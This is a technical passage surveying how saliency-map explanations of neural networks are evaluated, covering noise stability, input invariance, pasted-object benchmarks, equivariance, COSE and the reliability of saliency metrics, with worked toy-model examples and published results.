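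The ranking also changes with the experiment. Rong's group compared four versions of integrated gradients on CIFAR-10. In ROAR with the usual mean colour, the plain version came first, ahead of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. When they retrained with noisy linear imputation instead, ordinary SmoothGrad came first, and VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, the two winners on ImageNet in 2019, came last. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than ImageNet's and the network was different, so this doesn't overturn the ImageNet result, but it is a reason not to choose a saliency method based on that result.

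The case for retraining itself is stronger. Networks retrained on a random 10% of ImageNet's pixels did so well that the result needs explaining, and neither leakage nor negative scores can explain it, because the pixel positions were random.

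## Adding small noise to the input and comparing maps

A noise test needs neither a replacement value nor a retrained model, because the tester changes the input too little to affect the output much. If two photographs look identical and the model gives them the same prediction, most people expect nearly the same saliency map for both. The test works like this:

1. Compute the map for the original input.
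2. Draw a number of nearby inputs, for example by adding a small random amount to every feature.
3. Run the model on each one and discard any whose output differs noticeably from the original output.
4. Compute a new map for each remaining input, with the same target output.
5. Measure the distance between each new map and the original one, and keep the largest. Average the result over many inputs.

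Papers differ on step 3. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the predicted class stay the same, so the model's confidence could fall from 99% to 51%. The definition Yeh and colleagues use has no such check. It is safer to report how much the output changed alongside the result.

### The local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity

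Write φ(x) for the whole map at input x, and ‖v‖ for the length of a list of numbers v, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = max of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

Yeh's group proposed max-sensitivity, which leaves out the division:

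max-sensitivity(x) = max of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

For both measures, a lower value means a more stable map. The Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the map by the distance between the inputs, while max-sensitivity is the change alone. The difference matters for networks with ReLUs because their gradients can jump. Suppose the gradient is 0 on one side of a boundary and 1 on the other. Two inputs on opposite sides give a Lipschitz estimate of 1,000 if they are 0.001 apart and a million if they are 0.000001 apart. Max-sensitivity is 1 in both cases. Yeh and colleagues chose max-sensitivity partly because it stays finite as long as the saliency scores do.

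Small noise makes no sense for a feature such as "married" or "single". For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare each case only with real cases from the test set that lie within ε of it.

The toy model f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 0x₄ has the gradient (4, 2, 1, 0) at every input, so the gradient map never changes, and its local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity are both 0. Gradient times input gives the map (4x₁, 2x₂, x₃, 0). Raising x₁ by 0.1 changes this map by 0.4, and no other step of that length changes it more, so its local Lipschitz estimate is 4 and its max-sensitivity for r = 0.1 is 0.4.

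### Radius, norm, scaling and number of samples

The 0.4 depends on how the tester measures distance. It assumes the whole step has a length of at most 0.1. If each feature may move by up to 0.1 separately, as in the experiments by Yeh's group, all the scores can change at once and the maximum is 0.46. If the tester also scales every map to a length of 1 before comparing them, the maximum falls to 0.09. The order of the scores never changes, so a rank correlation between the maps would show perfect stability.

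Scaling is necessary when comparing methods whose scores have different units, since otherwise a method could look stable only because its scores are small. The noise radius needs to be small enough to leave the output almost unchanged. A radius of 0.1 is common, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, it lets each pixel change by a tenth of the full range, which people may well notice.

A random sample can only underestimate the maximum, because the worst nearby input may not be in it. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) show how large the gap can be for a model that applies a curved function to a weighted sum of the features. The change in this model's gradient is roughly proportional to the change in the sum. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every feature by a small amount ε in the direction of its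 weight changes the sum by 100ε. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is about ε, so fifty random samples would almost certainly miss the worst case.

A targeted search gets closer to the maximum. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each new input to try. They allowed 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. Some papers, such as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), avoid the problem by reporting the average change instead. An average is easier to estimate but doesn't reveal rare large changes.

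### How much the maps change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LIME and SHAP on tabular data, and seven methods on handwritten digits. Random noise barely changed the network's confidence in a digit, but it changed the maps considerably, most of all for LIME and for occlusion, which covers parts of the input in turn. They also searched for the small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would most alter its gradient map. The altered photograph looked the same, and the network's confidence went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the maps of the original and altered photographs were very different.

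They conclude that methods that alter the input and watch the output are less stable than gradient-based methods. Some of LIME's instability may come from its random sampling, as with RISE and SmoothGrad. If two runs on the same input produce maps that differ by 0.05, the same difference between maps for inputs 0.001 apart counts as a rate of change of 50. Running each method twice on the original input would show how much of the score comes from random sampling.

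Yeh and colleagues measured max-sensitivity on 50 images per dataset. They drew 50 random noisy copies of each image, changing each pixel by at most 0.1, and scaled every map to a length of 1. On this scale, opposite maps differ by 2 and maps with nothing in common by about 1.41. Gradient times input scored 0.56 on handwritten digits, 1.15 on CIFAR-10 and 1.16 on ImageNet. Integrated gradients was slightly more stable, scoring 0.47, 1.08 and 0.93. On the two photographic datasets, the noisy copy that changed the map most usually gave one that had little in common with the original.

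Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value in 512 ImageNet photographs by 8, on the usual 0 to 255 scale. For the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the 1,000 top-ranked pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average. Each image had roughly 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 2%. The general shape of the maps also stayed much the same, because importance mostly moved between nearby pixels. Comparing maps pixel by pixel can therefore make a map seem less stable than it looks as a heatmap.

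The maps changed much more when Ghorbani's group searched for perturbations that would distort them. They could move the centre of the map away from the object, or make the map of a truck highlight a cloud above it, while the predicted class stayed the same and the confidence changed little. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate. This matters if someone wants to hide what a model relies on, because anyone checking only the prediction would not notice the manipulation.

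### A stable map can be wrong

A constant map, which is the same for every input, gets a perfect max-sensitivity score of 0 whether it is flat, the toy model's wrong map B or the correct map A. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this, so they pair max-sensitivity with infidelity, the squared gap between predicted and actual output changes.

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), three gradient-based methods had max-sensitivities between 0.91 and 1.09 on 184 images, while the constant control maps scored 0. The paper rightly gives the controls no credit for this. But the constant maps also had an infidelity of about 1.1 to 1.2, compared with 1.22 for Grad-CAM++, 2.14 for a version of Grad-CAM and 3.31 for integrated gradients. The three methods were therefore less stable than the constant maps and no better at predicting how the model would respond.

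It is also useful to combine a noise test with a model sensitivity test, in which the tester scrambles the model's weights and checks whether the map changes. A constant map fails this test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* reports both tests for its own method, Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to produce the maps. Ra-NEM was the most stable method in the comparison, and its maps also changed when the model's weights did. The second result matters because a network that had only learned to outline objects could also be very stable.

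### Has the method failed, or has the model changed?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists instability under small input changes among the weaknesses of saliency maps, citing Ghorbani's paper. But Ghorbani and colleagues say the maps change because the network itself is fragile, not because the saliency methods are at fault. Each gradient map describes the model at one input, so the maps from before and after the noise can both be correct.

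The toy model supports them. When x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, its contribution to the output rises from 4 to 4.4, so gradient times input should change. A map that stayed at (4, 2, 1, 0) would be slightly wrong about the contributions.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable a map should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including background noise that matters for one image and not for the next. Someone who wants to learn about the thing being modelled, such as a disease, needs to see the features the model uses consistently. They suggest that a map for this second purpose may need to be even more stable than the model.

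Yeh and colleagues prove that if a map's predictions change much more under small noise than the model's output does, the map must have high infidelity for at least one nearby input. Great instability is therefore evidence of error when the scores are supposed to predict the effect of a substantial change, such as removing a region, but not when they describe only tiny changes. An unstable gradient map can correctly give the slope at a point and still be wrong about what would happen if part of the image disappeared.

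A tester can also try each map on both inputs to check whether the maps differ because of the model or the method. If each map predicts the output changes well for its own input and badly for the other, the model's behaviour has changed. If the two maps do about equally well on both inputs, the difference probably comes from the method.

A stability score also depends heavily on the model. The plain gradient scores 0 on any linear model, but 0.86 on the digit classifier used by Yeh's group. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a position paper, takes the view stated in its title. A claim such as "integrated gradients is stable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model.

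### Relative stability

Agarwal and colleagues argue that a map should change when the model's behaviour changes, even if the input has barely moved. In their example, a small network assigns neighbouring points to the same class, but its internal activations for some of them look more like those for the other class. They therefore compare the change in the map with the change inside the model:

relative stability = max of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / (size of the change in the model or input)

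The numerator divides by φ(x) feature by feature, so it uses the proportional change in each score. The denominator has three versions. Relative input stability uses the proportional change in the input, relative representation stability uses the proportional change in a hidden layer's activations, and relative output stability uses the change in the logits. Each denominator has a small minimum value to avoid division by zero. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable map.

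The representation version is the most relevant to the central dispute, since it allows for a large change in the map if the activations also changed a lot. The output version can be misleading. Suppose the toy model's x₁ rises by 0.05 and x₂ falls by 0.1. Their contributions change from 4 and 2 to 4.2 and 1.8, but the output stays at 7. Gradient times input gives the new contributions correctly, yet its relative output stability is very large because the denominator is at its minimum. The formulas also fail for x₄, whose score is zero, because a proportional change from zero is undefined.

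Agarwal's group compared six methods and a random control on three tabular datasets covering German credit applicants, US defendants and US adults' incomes. For each dataset and model, they took 100 test cases and made 50 noisy copies of each. None of the methods was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output versions of the test, beating the others by 12.7% on average. However, SmoothGrad averaged over noise with the same setting (0.05) as the test, which probably helped it.

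The experiment is also a limited test of the idea. For the neural networks, it used the first hidden layer's values before the ReLU, which are a linear function of the input and so may capture little of what the model does differently. A deeper network would also require choosing a layer. A constant map still scores 0 on all three versions because the score's numerator is always zero.

### When smoothing improves both scores

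Because SmoothGrad averages many maps, its result should be more stable than a single map. Yeh and colleagues prove that the smoothed map's max-sensitivity can't exceed the average max-sensitivity of the original maps around that input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that when SmoothGrad is applied to gradients, its Lipschitz constant is at most the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This bound gets tighter as the noise increases and doesn't depend on the number of features.

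Yeh's group show that smoothing can make a map more faithful as well as more stable. They construct a model with two features, a and b, in which only one feature affects the output at a time, and the active feature alternates as the gap between a and b grows. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the gradient is (1, 0) and the output is 16. Raising b to 12.1 changes the gradient to (0, 1).

The first gradient implies that b is irrelevant, but raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. The gradient averaged over a large area is close to (½, ½). This average hardly changes between inputs, and it correctly predicts that adding 4 to b will add 2 to the output.

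They also prove a general result:

infidelity of the smoothed map ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original maps nearby

C₁ is small when the model's response to a perturbation varies little between neighbouring inputs, relative to the size of the maps' errors. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small when the neighbouring maps' errors point in different directions and cancel out. If C₁ is 0.01 and C₂ is 0.5, the factor is 0.625, so smoothing is guaranteed to bring infidelity below the nearby average. If C₁ is 0.09 and C₂ is still 0.5, the factor is 1.25 and the theorem does not guarantee an improvement. The paper states the condition as C₁ ≤ 1/√2, but the bound makes sense only when C₁ is below ¼, since otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

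The table gives the results before and after smoothing, again with the gradient and guided backpropagation multiplied by the input.

| Method and dataset | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, handwritten digits | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| Gradient, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| Gradient, ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, handwritten digits | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 |
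| Integrated gradients, CIFAR-10 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| Integrated gradients, ImageNet | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation, handwritten digits | 0.58 → 0.29 | 2.38 → 1.88 |
| Guided backpropagation, CIFAR-10 | 1.18 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.93 |
| Guided backpropagation, ImageNet | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

Yeh and colleagues say that smoothing improved both scores in every case. The table has two ties, but neither score ever got worse. Stability improved greatly on digits and ImageNet, while infidelity on ImageNet improved very little. Moderate smoothing seems to have done no harm, and to have sometimes made the maps noticeably more faithful.

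When the group increased the smoothing radius on handwritten digits from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. Choosing the radius by stability alone would therefore make it too large. The two scores can also rank methods differently. On ImageNet, Square had the lowest infidelity but the highest max-sensitivity (1.33).

Adversarial training can also help. On handwritten digits, it reduced the max-sensitivity of gradient times input from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. A max-sensitivity of 2.32 is impossible for maps of length 1, so these figures must use a different scale from the table above. Infidelity may have fallen partly because the network's output changes less. Adversarial training also produces a new network, so it doesn't make the old network's maps any more reliable.

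### Replacing words in a text

Words are discrete, so Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, replace words rather than add a small amount of noise to them. They choose replacements that should leave the model's reasoning unchanged. For example, a model choosing between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" should rely on "keys", just as it should rely on "letters" after "The letters to the editor". They define input consistency as the Pearson correlation between the words' saliency scores before and after the replacement, and a high correlation counts in the saliency method's favour.

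Replacing a noun relies more than a noise test does on the assumption that the map should stay the same when the prediction does. It is a large change to the input, and a model may handle a common phrase differently from a rare one even if it predicts the same verb, so a low correlation between the maps could be correct. It also helps to include a control map that always gives the second word the highest score, because it would have a perfect correlation without using the model.

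### Checking whether the map and the output respond to the same features

*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) compares the map's response to masking with the model's. The test masks random groups of image regions and records, for each masked image, how much the model's confidence changed and how similar the new map is to the original. Combining the results over 5,000 masks gives each region one score for its effect on the prediction and another for its effect on the map. The final result is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the regions that matter more to the prediction also matter more to the map, and about 0 for random maps.

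A constant map shouldn't do well on this test, because no region affects it more than any other. But the test also penalises some correct maps. In the toy model, the gradient and gradient times input both give (4, 2, 1, 0). If the tester removes one feature at a time, removing x₁ changes the order of the gradient-times-input scores most, followed by x₂, x₃ and x₄. This matches the drops in output exactly, so the correlation is 1. The gradient map never changes, so it can't score well, even though it is identical to the gradient-times-input map on the original input.

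On 1,000 handwritten digits, nearly all the methods averaged above 0.6. LRP fell from 0.609 on the digits to −0.012 on CIFAR-10, where Grad-CAM scored 0.052, and neither CIFAR-10 score was better than that of random maps. DeepLIFT had the highest CIFAR-10 score, 0.351. The two experiments used different networks, so the images alone may not explain the fall. The test masks whole regions instead of adding small noise, and Tan acknowledges that the masked images are out-of-distribution.

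Tan also asked 21 people to rate a vision transformer's saliency maps for ImageNet photographs. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM did well in the ratings and on the test, while the gradient, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT did worse on both. Tan takes this as a sign that the test fits human intuition. But people's ratings can't show whether a map matches the model. The methods also ranked differently on CIFAR-10, where DeepLIFT was best and Grad-CAM was close to random.

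## Transforming the data in ways the model ignores

A noise test assumes that the model behaves almost the same way near the original input. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) avoid this assumption by building a second network that processes transformed data exactly as the first network processes the original data. Their requirement, which they call input invariance, is that the saliency map should stay the same if the network compensates exactly for a transformation.

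### Adding a constant to every input

The transformation adds the same list of numbers, m, to every input in the dataset, with one number for each feature. Each unit in a network's first layer computes a weighted sum w·x + b, where w stands for the unit's weights and b for its bias, a fixed number. The second network keeps the weights but has a bias of b − w·m. On the shifted input x + m, the unit then computes

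w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

which is what it computed before. Every later layer receives the same numbers, so the two networks have the same output for every input.

The two networks also have equal gradients, because a tiny change to a feature changes the first-layer sums equally in both, and the rest of the computation is identical. Gradient times input multiplies this shared gradient by x_i in the first network and by x_i + m_i in the second. The two scores therefore differ by m_i · ∂f/∂x_i, which is zero only if the shift m_i or the gradient is zero.

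The test works like this:

1. Choose m and add it to every input.
2. Copy the network and change the first-layer biases.
3. Run both networks on the whole test set and check that their logits agree to within rounding error.
4. Compute the map for the same input with each network, using the same target output, and compare the two maps.

Step 3 matters most for convolutional networks, which use the same bias at every position in the image. That bias can cancel a uniform shift but generally not a pattern such as a checkerboard. Even a uniform shift causes errors at the edges if the network pads images with zeros and the tester doesn't shift the padding too.

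In the toy model f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 0x₄, suppose the shift lowers x₁ by 1 and leaves the other features unchanged. The input (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0, 1, 1, 1). The bias must rise from 0 to 4 to compensate, so the second model is 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 0x₄ + 4. The output is still 7 and the gradient is still (4, 2, 1, 0), but gradient times input changes from (4, 2, 1, 0) to (0, 2, 1, 0), so x₁ now appears irrelevant.

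### Which methods passed

Kindermans and colleagues used handwritten digits and a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units. The network and its copy for shifted inputs both reached 98.3% accuracy. The original pixels ranged from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a shift of −1 made them range from −1 to 0. White pixels then have a value of zero, so gradient times input gives fully white strokes a score of zero and may highlight the black background instead.

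The gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet all passed. PatternNet estimates the part of the input that activates each unit. The table gives the results for methods that divide the output among the features. PatternAttribution, a relative of LRP, derives its reference point from the covariance of the training data, and adding a constant to the data doesn't change that covariance.

| Method | Shift of −1 everywhere | Checkerboard added to every image |
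|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Map changes | Map changes |
| LRP | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same map | Map changes |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |

SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it smoothed.

The black baseline sets every pixel to the lowest value in the dataset. The uniform shift lowers that value from 0 to −1, so the baseline moves with the data, but a single value can't match a checkerboard shift, which varies between pixels. The toy model has the same problem. If every feature originally runs from 0 to 1, the lowest value after the shift in x₁ is −1, and a baseline of −1 for all four features gives the scores (4, 4, 2, 0). Using each feature's own minimum gives the baseline (−1, 0, 0, 0), which recovers the scores (4, 2, 1, 0) and would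 adjust to any constant shift.

Kindermans's group also drew a cat by hand and calculated the shift that would make gradient times input show it as the explanation for one digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat also appeared in the maps from LRP and from integrated gradients with either baseline, but not in PatternAttribution's. Someone who controls the preprocessing could therefore plant a misleading explanation without changing any prediction. People would notice a cat in a map of a digit, but the group point out that a similar trick in an audio or language model might go unnoticed.

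The paper shows heatmaps and reports no scores, but its small experiment isn't a serious weakness because the algebra explains the main results. Reading too much into a pass is a bigger concern. PatternNet and PatternAttribution pass, but several of the same researchers had developed them. A constant map also passes, as it does in a noise test, and an edge filter passes the uniform shift because it measures differences in brightness.

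### Is the method at fault, or the baseline?

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the shifted toy model the same scores as gradient times input, (0, 2, 1, 0). If the user also shifts the baseline, to (−1, 0, 0, 0), the scores return to (4, 2, 1, 0).

Both maps satisfy completeness. The shifted model's output at all zeros is 4, and 0 + 2 + 1 equals 7 − 4. A shifted value of 0 for x₁ corresponds to 1 in the original data, so the zero baseline already contains x₁ at its full value. The map (0, 2, 1, 0) correctly explains the difference from that baseline, but that is probably not the difference the user had in mind.

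This is the main argument in the method's defence, and the principle behind it is older than the test. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved that a family of methods, including the straight-line averaging behind integrated gradients, satisfies affine scale invariance. This means that scores stay the same when someone rescales or shifts a feature and converts the input, the baseline and the model together. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) illustrates the property with a model that is converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. A baseline of 32°F has to become 0°C. If the user left it at 32, it would mean about 90°F, and few people would blame the saliency method for the new scores. According to *Why Groups Matter* (2024), Shapley values computed with a baseline also have this property.

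Kindermans and colleagues reply, in effect, that the user may not know which baseline is right, because the network's weights don't specify which value means that a feature is absent. They accept that many methods would pass if the user normalised the data to undo the shift, but argue that other transformations would need other fixes. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, also call the failures unexpected, because the shift contributes nothing to the prediction.

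For integrated gradients, the defence seems right, since the user can choose the baseline and should move it with the data. The defence is weaker for gradient times input and the common form of LRP, which have a fixed baseline of zero. Users of those methods have to prepare the data so that zero means absence, but in many image pipelines zero is a mid-grey. The test is therefore a good way to find mistakes in a particular pipeline, even where it doesn't refute the method.

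Whether the gradient passes also depends on the kind of transformation. Suppose someone records x₁ in units a tenth of the size, so its value becomes 10 and its coefficient 0.4. The output is still 7 and gradient times input is still (4, 2, 1, 0), but the gradient becomes (0.4, 2, 1, 0), and x₁ drops from first place to third. Kindermans's group acknowledge that the gradient passes only when both networks have the same weights. Integrated gradients passes the shift and the change of units, provided the user converts the baseline.

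### Pasting in an object that carries no class information

People are more likely to notice a dog pasted into a bedroom, and to look for meaning in it, than a constant shift. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a dataset called BAM by cutting objects out of one set of photographs and pasting them into scenes from another. It pairs each of 10 object types with each of 10 scene types, with 1,000 images per pair and the objects placed at random, so knowing the object doesn't help predict the scene. Yang and Kim trained one ResNet50 to classify the scenes and another to classify the objects.

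Yang and Kim then checked that the scene classifier relied little on the objects. Removing the object and restoring the scene behind it raised accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5%. Keeping the object and replacing the scene with grey lowered accuracy to 9.8%, about the same as guessing. Removing the object also raised the classifier's confidence in most images, though the paper gives the share as 79.5% in a table and 86.7% in the text. Because the objects slightly hurt the classifier and are not strictly irrelevant, Yang and Kim compare scores instead of expecting a score of zero.

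They scale each map to between 0 and 1, keep only the positive scores and average them over the object's region. Three measures use this average:

- The model contrast score is the object's average for the object classifier minus its average for the scene classifier. Higher is better.
- The input dependence rate is the percentage of images in which the object scores lower than the piece of scene it covers. Choosing regions at random gives about 50%.
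- The input independence rate uses a dog-like patch that a computer search has adjusted until adding it hardly changes the model's logits. The rate is the percentage of images in which the patch changes the region's average score by less than 10%.

Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM had the best model contrast score, and Grad-CAM and the gradient did best on input dependence. On input independence, most of the other methods gave the adjusted patch much higher scores than the original region in over 80% of images. Guided backpropagation kept highlighting the dog's edges even as the dog became less important to the classifier. The gradient did well on the other two measures but had a low contrast score, so the choice of method depends on which mistake matters most.

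Yang and Kim conclude that the common practice of multiplying a map by the input is questionable, but the input independence rate can penalise a correct map. In the toy model, raising x₂ to 2 and lowering x₃ to −1 changes their contributions from 2 and 1 to 4 and −1, so the output stays at 7. Gradient times input gives exactly these contributions, and their average stays at 1.5. But if the tester sets the negative score to zero, the average rises by 33% to 2, and the correct map fails the test.

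A second experiment shows why testers need to check what the model ignores. Yang and Kim trained ten scene classifiers on data in which a dog appeared in every image of one scene type for the first classifier, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. They expected the dog to matter less as it appeared in more scene types. For photographs of bamboo forest, which always contained the dog during training, removing it lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points when the dog appeared in one to six scene types. With seven or more, accuracy fell by at most 2 points. The classifiers seem to have stopped relying on the dog quite suddenly, and a tester who assumed they ignored any object found in half of the classes would have been wrong.

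Grad-CAM's scores followed these drops more closely than the other saliency methods' scores did. Because the drops fall into two groups, this mainly shows that Grad-CAM's scores distinguish dogs that matter from those that don't, not that they measure finer differences.

### Symmetries of the model

Some networks ignore a change by design. If a network averages over all positions before it classifies a heartbeat recording, it doesn't matter where in the recording the beat falls, provided that whatever moves off one end returns at the other. The saliency map shouldn't stay the same in this case. It should move with the heartbeat, a property called equivariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar measure it as

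equivariance = average similarity between the map of the moved input and the moved map of the original input

where the average covers every possible move, or a random sample if there are too many. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two maps are proportional to each other and 0 if they have nothing in common.

For example, f(x) = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² gives the same output whatever the order of the three values. For the input (2, 1, 0), integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the map (4, 1, 0). Shifting every value one place to the right gives the input (0, 2, 1) and the map (0, 4, 1). The map moves with the input, so the similarity is 1. With a baseline of (1, 0, 0), the original map is (3, 1, 0), which should move to (0, 3, 1), but the new map is (−1, 4, 1). Averaged over all three positions, the equivariance with this baseline is 0.97.

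Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that integrated gradients, gradient times input, and methods that replace one feature at a time are perfectly equivariant if the model is exactly invariant, the symmetry only rearranges features, and the rearrangement leaves the baseline unchanged. An all-black image meets the last condition, but an image of random pixels doesn't. The choice of baseline therefore matters as much here as it did for the constant shift.

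One study tested exactly invariant models on heartbeats, molecules, 3D shapes, film reviews and pictures of clothes, using between 433 and 1,000 examples from each dataset. Gradient SHAP and feature permutation, both of which use random baselines, failed the test. In five clothing examples chosen to illustrate the problem, the similarity for Gradient SHAP was only 0.06 to 0.21.

To check that the model ignores a transformation, the tester applies it to each input and compares the model's outputs before and after. Crabbé and van der Schaar's results show why near-agreement isn't enough. They also tested a network that was only approximately invariant to rotations and reflections. During training, its predictions stayed almost invariant while its gradient lost equivariance. With this network, on photographs in ten classes, integrated gradients scored 0.87, DeepLIFT 0.85 and Gradient SHAP 0.81.

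They describe this as a failure of the saliency methods, but the network may be the cause, as it may be when maps are unstable in a noise test. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(1000x₁) to a model changes its output by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 1. A low score is clear evidence against the method only if the model is exactly invariant to the transformation.

Equivariance also measures something different from max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in a map under small noise. On 1,000 heartbeats, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.62 to −0.23 across five methods. Less stable maps tended to be less equivariant, but not reliably enough for one test to replace the other.

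### COSE: when the prediction changes, the map should change

An edge filter moves with the image as well as any saliency map does, so a tester also needs to know whether a map changes when it should. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, combine both requirements in one score. They flip, rotate or move images, or change properties such as brightness, contrast and blur, and check whether the predicted class stays the same. The score has two parts:

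- Consistency is the average similarity of the maps when the class stays the same. If the transformation moved the image, the tester first moves the new map back.
- Sensitivity is the average of 1 minus the similarity when the class changes. This part also compares the trained network with earlier versions of itself, saved during training, that gave a different prediction.

COSE measures the similarity between maps with SSIM, a standard measure for comparing images that equals 1 for identical maps. The COSE score is the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity, as a percentage. A constant map has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0.

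Daroya's group trained eight types of network on each of five image datasets and compared seven saliency methods. The networks had seen the same kinds of transformation during training, which reduces the out-of-distribution problem. BlurIG and Guided IG are variants of integrated gradients that take a different path from the baseline to the image.

| Method | Overall COSE (higher is better) |
|---|---|
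| Grad-CAM | 64.66% |
| BlurIG | 63.23% |
| Integrated gradients | 61.33% |
| LIME | 60.11% |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94% |
| Guided IG | 54.73% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59% |

Grad-CAM had the highest score in 65% of the settings. It did badly on bird species with a ResNet50, where it scored 44.01% and integrated gradients scored 60.05%. Daroya and colleagues suggest that its broad highlights miss the small details that distinguish one species from another. They also found that every method scored higher on transformers than on convolutional networks.

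A method whose maps have the same average similarity whether or not the prediction changes can have a COSE of at most 50%. If that similarity is s, its consistency is s and its sensitivity is 1 − s, so its COSE is 2s(1 − s). Grad-CAM++ and Guided IG score less than five points above this limit. A score above 50% doesn't prove that a method follows the model, because stronger transformations alter the pixels more and are also more likely to change the prediction. An edge filter might therefore exceed 50% too, but the comparison doesn't include one.

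Sorting by predicted class misses large changes in confidence, as it does in noise tests, and can also exaggerate small ones. Suppose the toy model assigns an input to class A if the output is above 6.5. Lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.8 reduces the output to 6.2 and changes the class, but gradient times input correctly changes only from (4, 2, 1, 0) to (3.2, 2, 1, 0). COSE counts this small change as poor sensitivity. Testers can reduce this problem by leaving out pairs where the class changed but the logits barely did.

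## Checking the tests and choosing a set

Researchers don't know the correct saliency maps for real networks, so they can't directly check whether a test gives the right results. They can check whether the test is reliable, meaning that its results stay consistent when nothing relevant has changed. A test must be reliable to measure anything well, but reliability doesn't show that it measures the right thing.

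Dembinsky and colleagues note that earlier reviews each listed between 10 and 90 metrics. Their own review sorts the metrics by seven desirable properties of an explanation: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Removal tests fit best under fidelity, and noise tests under continuity. When a paper reports two or three metrics out of so many, it matters whether a different choice would have changed the result.

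### Agreement between images and between tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) takes its checks from psychology, where a good test should give similar results whoever administers it. The paper treats each image as a separate examiner and compares the rankings of saliency methods across images.

They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (86% accuracy) and used all 10,000 test images. The four saliency methods were the size of the gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives only positive scores. The output of a Sobel edge filter served as a control map. They scored the maps with AOPC in both removal orders and with faithfulness correlation, replacing pixels with either the mean colour or random colours.

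To measure whether the images agreed, they used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if every image ranks the methods in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The table gives α for the four methods without the edge filter, with 100 pixels removed for AOPC:

| Test | Mean colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF | 0.37 | 0.13 |
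| AOPC, LeRF | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest value in the whole experiment was 0.48, and that ranking included the edge filter, which most images placed low.

These values are easier to interpret with only two methods. If the better method wins on a share p of a large number of images, α is (2p − 1)². Winning on 60% of the images gives an α of 0.04, winning on 85% gives 0.49, and reaching 0.65 takes about 90%. A low α is therefore compatible with a clear difference in the averages, since a 60% win rate over 10,000 images is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the average is then a poor guide to which method has the better map for a single image, which a doctor looking at one scan needs to know.

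The average scores also ranked the methods inconsistently. Under MoRF, gradient times input came first with the mean colour and DeepSHAP came first with random colours. Under LeRF, the order was nearly reversed. Gradient times input came last, and the top maps included deep Taylor decomposition and the edge filter, a control that doesn't use the model.

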